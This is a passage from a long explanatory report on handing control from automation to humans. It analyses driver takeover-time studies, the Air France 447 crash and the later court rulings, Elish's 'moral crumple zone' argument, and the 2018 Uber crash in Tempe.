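where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For seven seconds the bracket comes to 1.54, and about 6 per cent of drivers take longer. For ten seconds it comes to 2.23, and about 1.3 per cent take longer, or 13 drivers in every 1,000. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put fewer than one driver in 1,000 beyond ten seconds, so ignoring the skew would hide nearly all of the slow ones.

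The assumed standard deviation of 2 seconds is reasonable but perhaps a little high. In the experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, the younger readers averaged 3.61 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.79. The 12 per cent gap between mean and median also implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 seconds if the distribution is log-normal. Using 1.8 seconds lowers the share of times above ten seconds to 0.8 per cent, while using 2.5 raises it to 2.6 per cent.

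Allowing for the slowest few drivers requires a much longer time budget. In the example, 10.5 seconds is long enough for 99 per cent of drivers to make a first input, but covering 99.9 per cent takes 15.6 seconds.

These percentages are illustrative and do not predict how many users would miss a ten-second transition period. Many drivers in the pooled data had only five seconds, and people behave differently when they have ten. The data also leave out drivers who never responded, since they have no takeover time to average. If 1 per cent of drivers never respond, which is again an assumption, the share who have not taken over after ten seconds rises from 1.3 to about 2.3 per cent. Doubling the time to 20 seconds would then be enough for almost all the slow drivers, but would not help the 1 per cent who never respond.

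Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget.

### Touching the controls and being in control

A driver's first input may come before she has properly looked at the road. For *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) filmed 48 Volvo employees following another car round a Swedish test track to see what they did and in what order. For 33 of them the car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was driving it with a hidden steering wheel. After half an hour the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car three seconds away. The takeover request had come either 9 or 18 seconds before the participants would have reached the dummy.

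The drivers glanced at the instrument display after about 0.8 seconds. On average, they had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds, slightly before they first looked at the road at roughly three seconds. They switched the automation off after 4.4 seconds if the request came late and 5.0 if it came early. Their eyes settled on the road for good after 5.7 seconds in the late group and 9.3 in the early group. One woman took especially long because she had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook.

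All 33 avoided the dummy car, but the late group swerved harder, with peak sideways acceleration about 1.6 times that of the early group. The remaining 15 participants had used adaptive cruise control, which manages only the speed, so they had been steering all along. They swerved less sharply than the late group but more sharply than the early group, even though the early group had just been reading or using a phone.

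Drivers can take even longer to become steady at the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced drivers in a University of Leeds simulator, where the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour. In one drive the automation switched off after every six minutes of use, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds.

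The drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds. They then made far more, and the car's position in its lane varied more. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds, when a car at that speed has travelled more than a kilometre. A researcher who stopped measuring after ten seconds might have thought the drivers were doing well, when many had probably not yet started to steer properly.

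The drivers' gaze showed a similar pattern. It stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds when the automation switched off because they were looking away, but was steadier after the regular switch-offs. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better if they expect to. That is plausible, but the irregular switch-offs were designed to happen when drivers were least attentive, so the comparison mixes the effects of expectation and inattention.

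Part of the 40-second delay is time that a takeover request would have given the drivers beforehand, because the paper describes no warning period before the automation switched off. The figure also measures how long drivers took to steer steadily, and a driver who is correcting her steering more than usual is not necessarily about to crash. But she would find it hard to respond if a lorry pulled across in front of her, and she may already be legally responsible as the driver.

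Very short takeover times can be a bad sign. When Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds to deal with a hazard, those given five responded sooner, after 2.10 seconds instead of 2.89. But drivers taking over from automation steered late or strayed out of their lane, and some of their accelerations were two to three times those of people who had been driving manually. A carmaker that minimised takeover time might therefore frighten more drivers without reducing crashes.

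Researchers who recommend a time budget seem to allow for this. Liang and colleagues looked at experiments that had recommended one and calculated the takeover buffer, which is the time left after the driver's first input. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.0 seconds, so the recommended budgets gave drivers, on average, more than twice as long after the first input as before it.

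Recommended time budgets still range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because there is no agreed test of a good takeover. One group judged ten seconds acceptable because it was safe and did not prolong the takeover. Another asked older people about their experience and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15. That preference may show that many of them would find ten seconds unpleasant, but it does not show that they need 45 seconds to take over safely, and a legal minimum has to put safety first.

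### Crashes with and without a warning

The dummy-car experiment repeated an earlier one by Victor and colleagues, with an important change. In the original, people supervised a nearly perfect assisted-driving system for half an hour. Their instructions left them responsible for the driving, and they got no warning before the car ahead swerved away. About a third of them hit the dummy car. Those who crashed said they had expected their own car to deal with it.

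Many people whose job was to watch the road crashed, while people who were free to read a magazine did not, because they got a clear request to take over in good time. The two experiments were separate and neither was large, so the exact difference means little, but they suggest that a driver's understanding of whose turn it is to act matters at least as much as where she is looking.

A simulator study in California, led by Camila Correa-Jullian of the University of California, Los Angeles, varied the warnings given to 72 participants. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, which describes the study, puts the probability of a collision at 6 per cent for drivers who got a timely warning and at up to 52 per cent for drivers who got none. Dense traffic also made driving worse, often by enough to outweigh the benefit of the warning.

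*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated car followed another at a safe distance, then began to follow it too closely without announcing any fault. In half of the runs, when a collision was less than five seconds away, an on-screen message told the driver to brake. The driver could take over at any time.

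The study's design limits what these percentages can show. Only 50 of the 72 volunteers produced usable data, all aged 19 to 39. The simulator was a seat, a gaming wheel and three monitors. The warning was purely visual, the weakest kind in the pooled data, so a sound or vibration might have prevented more collisions. But the protocol mentions no film or game to distract the drivers. Someone absorbed in a film would probably do even worse in a silent failure than these participants, who already did badly. The result supports the Law Commissions' view that a self-driving car should not depend on its user to notice a hazard unprompted.

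### Drivers who do not take over

Drivers given more time to take back control do not necessarily use it. In *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control*, Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied routine handovers with no hazard ahead. They combined data from several experiments in a high-fidelity simulator, in conditions like the slow motorway traffic where current Level 3 systems operate. Drivers had 4, 6, 8, 10 or 15 seconds to take over.

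Some drivers failed to resume control when given 4, 6, 8 or even 10 seconds. The success rate was lowest with 4 seconds, but it was also lower with 10 seconds than with 6, 8 or 15, which is hard to explain by lack of time alone. Drivers with 10 seconds may have felt less hurried and started later, or the experiments that supplied the data may have differed in some other way. This one odd result is not a good reason to give drivers less time.

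Drivers who glanced at the road and put a hand on the wheel early were more likely to take back control successfully, however much time they had. Even with the longer periods, they generally had to begin within a few seconds. A driver who does nothing for five seconds may not have noticed or understood the request, and another five seconds of the same signal may not help.

A driver who is responding slowly needs more time, while one who has not started to respond needs a stronger signal or a car that stops safely on its own. Sensors in the car can distinguish the two cases by detecting a glance at the road or a hand on the wheel. These early movements are more useful as a warning sign than takeover time, which can be measured only after the takeover.

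### From the simulator to the road

Drivers in a simulator might respond more slowly than they would in a real car because they cannot be hurt, or more quickly because they know that something is likely to happen. Zhang and colleagues accept that the exact times may not carry over to real driving, but they think the direction of the effects probably does. For example, if using a phone delays drivers' responses in a simulator, it is likely to delay them on a motorway too.

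Liang and colleagues report data on 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the pooled experiments, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But manufacturers' test cars usually carry trained drivers who, unlike the woman with her film, have the job of watching the road, so these times don't prove that ordinary drivers are twice as fast on real roads as in experiments.

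A better comparison comes from *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), which also used a test track and a hidden driver. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet for either 4.5 or 14 minutes while the car seemed to drive itself. They then had to take over and steer through cones laid out like roadworks, at 60 to 70 kilometres an hour. The request came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. On average they took 3.22 seconds to switch the automation off, almost exactly the 3.20 seconds predicted for a ten-second budget from Zhang and colleagues' mostly simulator-based data. This is only one small study, but it suggests that simulators give roughly the right average takeover time for alert people.

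Simulators may exaggerate how badly people drive after a period of automation. Several simulator experiments found large automation aftereffects, meaning that people drove worse after using automation, for example by steering late or swerving too hard. On the test track, nobody crashed, and drivers began steering for the cones slightly earlier after automation than when they had been driving all along. But their average top speed was about 68 kilometres an hour instead of 65, and they accelerated and swerved somewhat harder.

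Early warning and practice, rather than real cars, may explain why people drove better on the test track. In most simulator experiments the request to take over and the hazard arrive together, so the driver has to put down her game, find the wheel and avoid a crash all at once. On the test track the request came five to seven seconds before the cones were visible, and most drivers had their hands on the wheel and the automation off by then. They had also driven through the cones before. The experiment cannot separate the effects of realism, early warning and practice. If early warning is the main reason, the result is encouraging for planned handovers such as a motorway exit, but less so for cases where a car detects roadworks only at the last moment.

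A study on public roads, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that all the drivers took over safely and were driving steadily within five seconds, much sooner than the 35 to 40 seconds measured in Leeds. But the drivers faced no hazard after the request to take over, and the researchers may have defined steady driving differently. The two results are too far apart for an average to be useful. Five seconds is probably closer to the truth for a quiet road with nothing to avoid, but nobody has shown that it holds in heavy traffic.

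### Sleepy drivers

British law will require the user to stay awake, but long periods with nothing to do are likely to make people drowsy. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness because many of the papers did not record it. Their closest figure, the extra 1.19 seconds for people who had their eyes closed, comes from very few experiments. Volunteers who close their eyes on instruction know that a request to take over is coming and are ready for it. Someone who has dozed off may take much longer to respond, or may sleep through the first signal and would then be left out of the average.

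On the test track, drivers took an average of 3.53 seconds to take back control after 14 minutes of automation and 2.91 seconds after 4.5 minutes. Fatigue was probably not the main cause of the difference, because four of the 17 drivers failed at their first attempt after the longer drive by not holding down the two off buttons for the required 0.6 seconds. Without those four, the average after 14 minutes was 3.12 seconds.

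Longer periods of automation may do more harm. Pipkorn and colleagues describe two simulator experiments, one comparing 10 minutes with an hour and the other comparing 25 minutes with 50. After the longer drives, people swerved harder, and more of them crashed or lost control. In the first experiment, the average takeover time rose by only half a second. If fatigue was the cause, it affected how people drove far more than how soon they touched the controls, so a regulator who looked only at takeover times could easily miss it.

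### Drivers who have used the system for months

Practice helps in the short term. People are about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Of the 129 pooled experiments, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, so many of the published averages come from people who had taken over several times within about an hour. A new owner whose first takeover request comes on a motorway is likely to be slower than those averages.

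The effect of months of use is much less clear, because experience could both help and hinder drivers. A regular user learns what the signal means and where the controls are. She also learns that the car can almost always drive without her help, so she may become more absorbed in her film or sit with her feet up. Her driving skills may also fade, as we would expect from Bainbridge's argument about automation. The drivers who hit the dummy car had come to rely on a nearly perfect system within half an hour, and months of trouble-free motorway driving could increase that reliance.

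Experiencing failures has the opposite effect. In the California study, participants' agreement that an automated car would feel safe fell from 74 per cent to 28 per cent after four short drives in which the car followed too closely. Real users will rarely learn this way, because a good system might fail only once a year, while experiments fit several failures into an hour.

The four people whose attempts failed on the test track had all practised with the buttons that day, and three of them did the longer drive last, when the most time had passed since their practice. If some people can forget a simple procedure within half an hour, an owner who has not had a takeover request since the summer could well get it wrong in December. Letting drivers take over by steering or braking would avoid this mistake, but it would not restore their feel for the road. When companies estimate how often users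 will miss a request, as the Law Commissions wanted, records from cars that people have owned for a year would be a much better basis than another short simulator study.

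## What has aviation learned from automation handing control to pilots?

A pilot can take the controls almost instantly and still crash. On 1 June 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, and one of the copilots took over at once. By the usual measure of takeover time, he did very well. But within about a minute the aircraft was stalling, although its engines and controls worked. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, killing all 228 people on board. In May 2026, after 17 years of legal argument, a French appeal court convicted both the manufacturer and the airline of manslaughter.

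### The first 46 seconds

The flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris carried three pilots so that each could rest. Shortly after two in the morning, the captain left the cockpit to the two copilots. The 32-year-old in the right seat was flying and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The 37-year-old in the left seat was monitoring and had 4,479. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators (BEA), reconstructs what followed.

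An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. At 2:10:05 the measured speeds no longer agreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, with a light and a loud alarm, and the system that controls the engines' thrust disconnected too.

The computers also changed how the aircraft responded to the pilots. Under "normal law", they stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, meaning that the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Without reliable airspeed readings, they switched to an "alternate law" that lacked this protection. The aircraft felt much the same as before when the pilots raised or lowered the nose, but its response was unfamiliar when they rolled left or right.

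The flying pilot said "I have the controls" and his colleague acknowledged it. The aircraft had rolled eight degrees to the right in two seconds. The flying pilot overcorrected and pulled the nose up sharply. Both men could tell that the autopilot had disconnected, but they could not tell why. A stall warning sounded briefly, and the monitoring pilot asked what it was.

Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of the pilots said "we've lost the speeds" and then mentioned alternate law. The pilots therefore knew quite early that their speed readings were unreliable, which was the most important fact. Air France had a procedure for this situation, which relied on setting a suitable nose angle and engine thrust, but neither pilot called for it.

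The screen that lists faults gave the pilots little help. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screen displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. A French judge later criticised Airbus because the aircraft sent engineers on the ground more detailed alerts than it showed the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023).

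Meanwhile the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. The pilots could have known this from their altitude and nose-angle displays, which still worked. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. The monitoring pilot could not easily see what his colleague was doing, because each pilot has his own small sidestick.

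The speed display on the left recovered after 29 seconds. The flying pilot's display may have been wrong for as long as 61 seconds, partly because the monitoring pilot, trying to help, switched it to another sensor just as the original was about to recover. If the pilots had held a sensible attitude and thrust for half a minute, they would probably have had a correct speed display again and the event would have been a minor incident.

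### From the stall warning to the sea

Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall, and neither pilot mentioned the stall.

The evidence was there, in the form of a recorded voice repeating the word "stall" and a strong shaking of the aircraft. It would be easy to conclude that the pilots simply ignored it. The BEA gave several reasons why they may have missed or disbelieved it:

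- Another alert had already sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.
- No display showed the angle at which the wings were meeting the air.
- Guide bars on the main display had disappeared and come back, and at times they directed the pilot to raise the nose.
- The flying pilot seems to have thought the aircraft was going too fast, and his training had linked shaking with excessive speed as well as with stalling.

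On this aircraft, only an approaching stall causes that kind of shaking, so what pilots had learned on the last point was wrong. Many pilots also believed that an Airbus could not stall. That was reasonably accurate in normal law, but the aircraft was no longer in that mode.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft was near 35,000 feet with its nose up, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Then the stall warning stopped, because the software rejected the wing-angle readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots and could not sound the warning without them. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he seems to have responded by raising the nose again, which silenced it.

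The captain had experience the copilots lacked, but he had missed the events that explained what he was seeing. His colleagues told him they had lost control and tried everything. The BEA thought that by about 2:12 only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have saved the aircraft. Experts cited by the appeal court thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. On either view, even though the crew had started seven miles up, they had about two minutes at most to work out what was wrong.

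### What "I have the controls" settles

When two pilots share an aircraft, each may believe the other is flying, or both may try to fly at once. To prevent both mistakes, one pilot claims the controls aloud and the other confirms aloud. Without the confirmation, the first pilot cannot be sure that the other has heard and let go.

The exchange worked when the autopilot disconnected. It broke down 92 seconds later, when the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority, which made his sidestick override the other. The flying pilot almost immediately took priority back without saying anything. Near the end, when it was far too late for a handover to matter, both men were moving their sticks at the same time, and the flying pilot told his colleague to take the controls.

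Pilots can state clearly who is flying without establishing what that pilot intends or who is in command. The flying pilot never told his colleague how he was trying to control the aircraft's pitch, so his colleague could correct the aircraft's movements but not the thinking behind them. The captain had implicitly chosen the flying pilot as his stand-in, but he did so before the second copilot came to the cockpit. After the disconnection, leadership passed to the more experienced copilot without either of them mentioning it.

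An autopilot's disconnect warning does less than the spoken exchange. It signals clearly that the autopilot has stopped flying, but not why, which other systems have changed, or what the pilot should do first. It also requires no reply, and the autopilot has already disconnected when the alarm sounds, whether or not anyone is ready to take over.

In the terms used for cars, the time budget was zero, so even a perfect pilot would have had a negative takeover buffer. But an aircraft in steady flight at high altitude is not usually in immediate danger when the automation stops. Flight 447 still had some margin after the autopilot disconnected, and the crew used it up by climbing.

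### Skills the pilots had never practised

Bainbridge worried that operators who watch a machine lose skills they once had. The copilots' problem was partly different, because they had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed readings there. They had almost no chance to learn this at work either, since airline pilots did not normally fly by hand in the cruise.

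The pilots' logbooks show that many hours in the air can include little time in the busiest parts of a flight. In the six months before the accident, the flying pilot spent 368 hours in the air but made only 16 landings, or one for every 23 hours. In the last 30 days he made one. These figures don't measure how well he could fly, but they show that total hours are a poor guide to how much a pilot has practised handling the aircraft himself.

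Both copilots had practised losing their speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but in that exercise the readings disagreed and no fault messages appeared. Over the Atlantic, so many messages appeared that they displaced one another on the screen. The BEA thought this difference might explain why the pilots did not connect the situation with the procedure they had learned. Their stall training had also differed from what they faced over the Atlantic. They had done a session or two at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew the warning was coming.

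Knowing what is coming also removes the surprise. The BEA attributed the flying pilot's first harsh movements to the startle effect, the abrupt physical and emotional reaction to something unexpected, and did not find his surprise unusual. A startled person finds it harder to remember what he knows and tends to fall back on simple rules. The pilot may have fallen back on a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees, which he had memorised for stall warnings just after take-off but was badly wrong at 35,000 feet.

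Because one crash cannot show how often surprise has such effects, the BEA also examined earlier flights on which crews had lost their speed readings in the cruise. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant, and none applied the emergency manoeuvre. This makes it hard to dismiss flight 447's pilots as unusually bad. But the known earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths, so ignoring the procedure was usually survivable. The long climb seems to have set flight 447's crew apart, and the BEA could offer only possible explanations for it.

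An internal Air France safety study, done after several earlier events, had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined. Automation may have contributed, but the BEA's account of the study does not separate its effect from those of recruitment and training.

### Changes to training and design

The BEA recommended that the European Aviation Safety Agency, the EU's aviation regulator, require regular exercises in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also wanted pilots to practise in each mode the flight computers can switch to, and to learn the physics of high-altitude flight through practical exercises as well as in the classroom. It criticised existing training for failing to develop or test pilots' ability to react to the unexpected.

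More practice should help pilots handle the aircraft, but preparing them for surprise is harder. Instructors cannot reproduce every combination of faults, and a simulator exercise that every pilot has heard about is no longer surprising. Researchers face much the same problem when they test drivers who know an alarm will sound.

Among its recommendations about the aircraft, the BEA asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, the one measurement that would have shown the stall directly. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the type of probe that froze, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had reviewed the problem and decided not to require the change.

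Most fundamentally, the BEA criticised the assumptions behind these decisions. Engineers and regulators had treated the loss of all speed readings as manageable because they expected a crew to steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure. Both defences depended on the same two startled pilots, and when they failed to steady the aircraft, they also lost the chance to work out what was wrong. The same weakness could affect any system that relies on a person both to take control and to diagnose the fault.

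### Acquitted in 2023, convicted in 2026

The BEA left blame to the courts, where the criminal case against Airbus and Air France took much longer than the BEA's investigation. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal court revived it in 2021, and a Paris court acquitted both companies in April 2023.

The 2023 court found four negligent acts by Airbus, including failures to replace the probes and to see a pattern in airlines' reports. Accounts differ on whether it found one or two by Air France. The Jakarta Post's *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2023) counted two, both concerning how the airline circulated a note about the probes. But the judge ruled that a probable link between negligence and the deaths was not enough for a conviction. The companies remained liable to pay compensation.

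Prosecutors had concluded at that trial that the evidence did not establish blame, but they appealed. A new hearing ran from September to November 2025. On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

The appeal court's summary, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), lists four faults by Airbus. The company did not provide a message explaining the origin of the failure, did not introduce a stall recovery procedure before the accident, underestimated the danger of losing the speed readings, and was slow to inform airlines. The court also faulted Air France for training its pilots inadequately and making too little use of its crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the defence's argument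 that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about causation, that is, whether the pilots would have acted differently if the companies had done better. The argument about the missing message is persuasive, because the monitoring pilot was reading the screen aloud and would probably have read out the cause too. The argument about the stall procedure is weaker, because a procedure helps only pilots who know which problem they have, and these pilots never recognised the stall. Better training in recognising a stall might have made more difference than the procedure.

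The court also described the companies as "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). If the court meant that the pilots' actions played no part, its statement is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account. The two are more compatible if the court meant that the pilots did not deserve blame for their actions. The BEA had traced the pilots' mistakes to training, confusing displays and poor use of earlier incidents, which are largely the faults that the court found. The president of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

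The convictions may be overturned. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which could order another trial. Airbus argued in its statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions.

In another case, a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter in September 2026, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported. One of its aircraft had stalled at high altitude in icing conditions in 2014, and all 116 people on board had died. French courts are evidently willing to hold a company criminally responsible after a crash in which the crew lost control, but it is unclear whether they can do so within a reasonable time. The BEA took about three years to publish its final report on flight 447, including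 a two-year search for the wreckage, while the families waited almost 17 years for a conviction that can still be appealed.

That contrast gives some support to the UK Law Commissions' view that investigators and regulators should deal with most failures of self-driving cars. But the BEA's investigation did not give the families what they wanted from the courts. The fine was worth a few minutes of either company's revenue, and it mattered to the families mainly because it came with a guilty verdict.

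### How far the comparison with driving goes

Unlike the woman watching a film in her car, an airline pilot has trained for years, regularly practises emergencies in a simulator and has a colleague beside him. His job is to supervise the autopilot, so in that respect he is more like the driver of a Level 2 car than a user-in-charge, who may look away. If a pilot with these advantages can misunderstand a handover this badly, an ordinary driver who has just looked up from a film should not be expected to do better in an equally confusing one.

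But most handovers on the road should be less confusing. The pilots were flying at night in cloud and depended on instruments, some of which were wrong. A driver can usually see the road, and steering around a row of cones is close to what she does every day. She can also avoid the cones without understanding why her car handed back control, whereas the pilots needed to know which readings to trust.

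A crew at cruising height may also have minutes before hitting anything, while a driver may have seconds. But the crew can have much less time to keep the aircraft under control. Flight 447 left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the disconnection, not much longer than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in the Leeds simulator needed to steady their steering. The pilots' real advantage was that the best first response was to do very little, whereas a driver who holds her course towards a closed lane will hit something.

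A car has the great advantage that it can stop, whereas flight 447's computers could not halt the aircraft while the pilots worked out what had happened. A car therefore depends less on a startled person, provided it detects that it needs help. The ability to stop is of little use if the car fails to detect this, or if the driver takes over and steers the wrong way.

A second person can help but can also cause problems. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb within seconds, whereas a driver alone would have to notice such an error herself. But he also prolonged the fault in his colleague's speed display and briefly took the controls from him. Two people help most when each knows what the other is doing. Similarly, a driver whose car keeps helping with the steering after she has taken the wheel needs to know how much of the steering is hers.

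## Who has been blamed when a person failed to take over in time?

In the United States, prosecutors have mostly charged the person at the controls, while a civil jury has divided the blame between a driver and a carmaker. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state convicted the safety driver but never charged the company. A Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a woman in Florida in 2019, and a jury held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla owes about $243 million unless its appeal succeeds. In experiments, people who read about such crashes often blame the human more than the machine when both have made mistakes, though not all studies find this.

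### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can take the moral and legal blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main evidence comes from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described the plant's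 problems as systemic, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish finds the same pattern in American news coverage of Air France 447, which concentrated on the pilots.

A moral crumple zone can result from how a system divides up the work, even if nobody intends it, whereas a scapegoat is usually someone others choose to blame to protect themselves. Elish's best example of a moral crumple zone comes from the rules for autopilots. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and under the certification standard, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it gives that time and the handover still goes wrong, the autopilot has met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having malfunctioned.

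Elish does not think operators are blamed every time. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians saw an error message that indicated no dose had been delivered, so they repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they could not have known about the fault, and because investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

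Two accidents and a selection of headlines are weak evidence for a general tendency, and Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Evidence for her argument therefore has to show that an operator's blame exceeded their control, which requires a close look at what they could have done. Court cases are a stricter test than headlines because the other side can respond.

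### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

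The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and it used the car's own data to reconstruct the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
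| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and finally "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about one second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
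| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect pedestrians to do this.

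When the software did recognise the emergency, it followed its design and did not brake hard. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause in which the system could check the hazard or the driver could intervene. The system did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though hitting someone at a lower speed is far less likely to kill them. A rough calculation suggests that braking at the system's maximum force as soon as it recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 20 miles an hour.

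Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. It solved both problems before it resumed testing that December. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, though these results probably overstate its performance slightly because the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

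### What the safety driver could have done

The alert left Vasquez a time budget of 0.2 seconds, far less than drivers in the pooled experiments needed to respond, so she would have had no chance if she had been relying on it. Her takeover time by the usual definition was only 0.18 seconds, which is very fast, but she had already looked up and seen Herzberg.

But the driver's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. A driver coming out of the bend before the crash site could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. That is little time, but a driver who was already watching could probably have stopped, or at least slowed down a great deal.

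Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. But according to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, which would still mean she was not watching the road.

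Uber should also have expected inattention like hers. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cited research showing that people become worse at spotting an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer, a problem known as automation complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one, which let it run more cars. The second person's main task was to record unusual events, but having a colleague in the next seat would also have made it hard for her to look at a phone for 26 seconds.

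Uber filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. It knew that some drivers broke its phone policy, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal fault, so the order of these findings matters less than it might seem, but newspapers and prosecutors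 repeat the phrase "probable cause".

### One conviction

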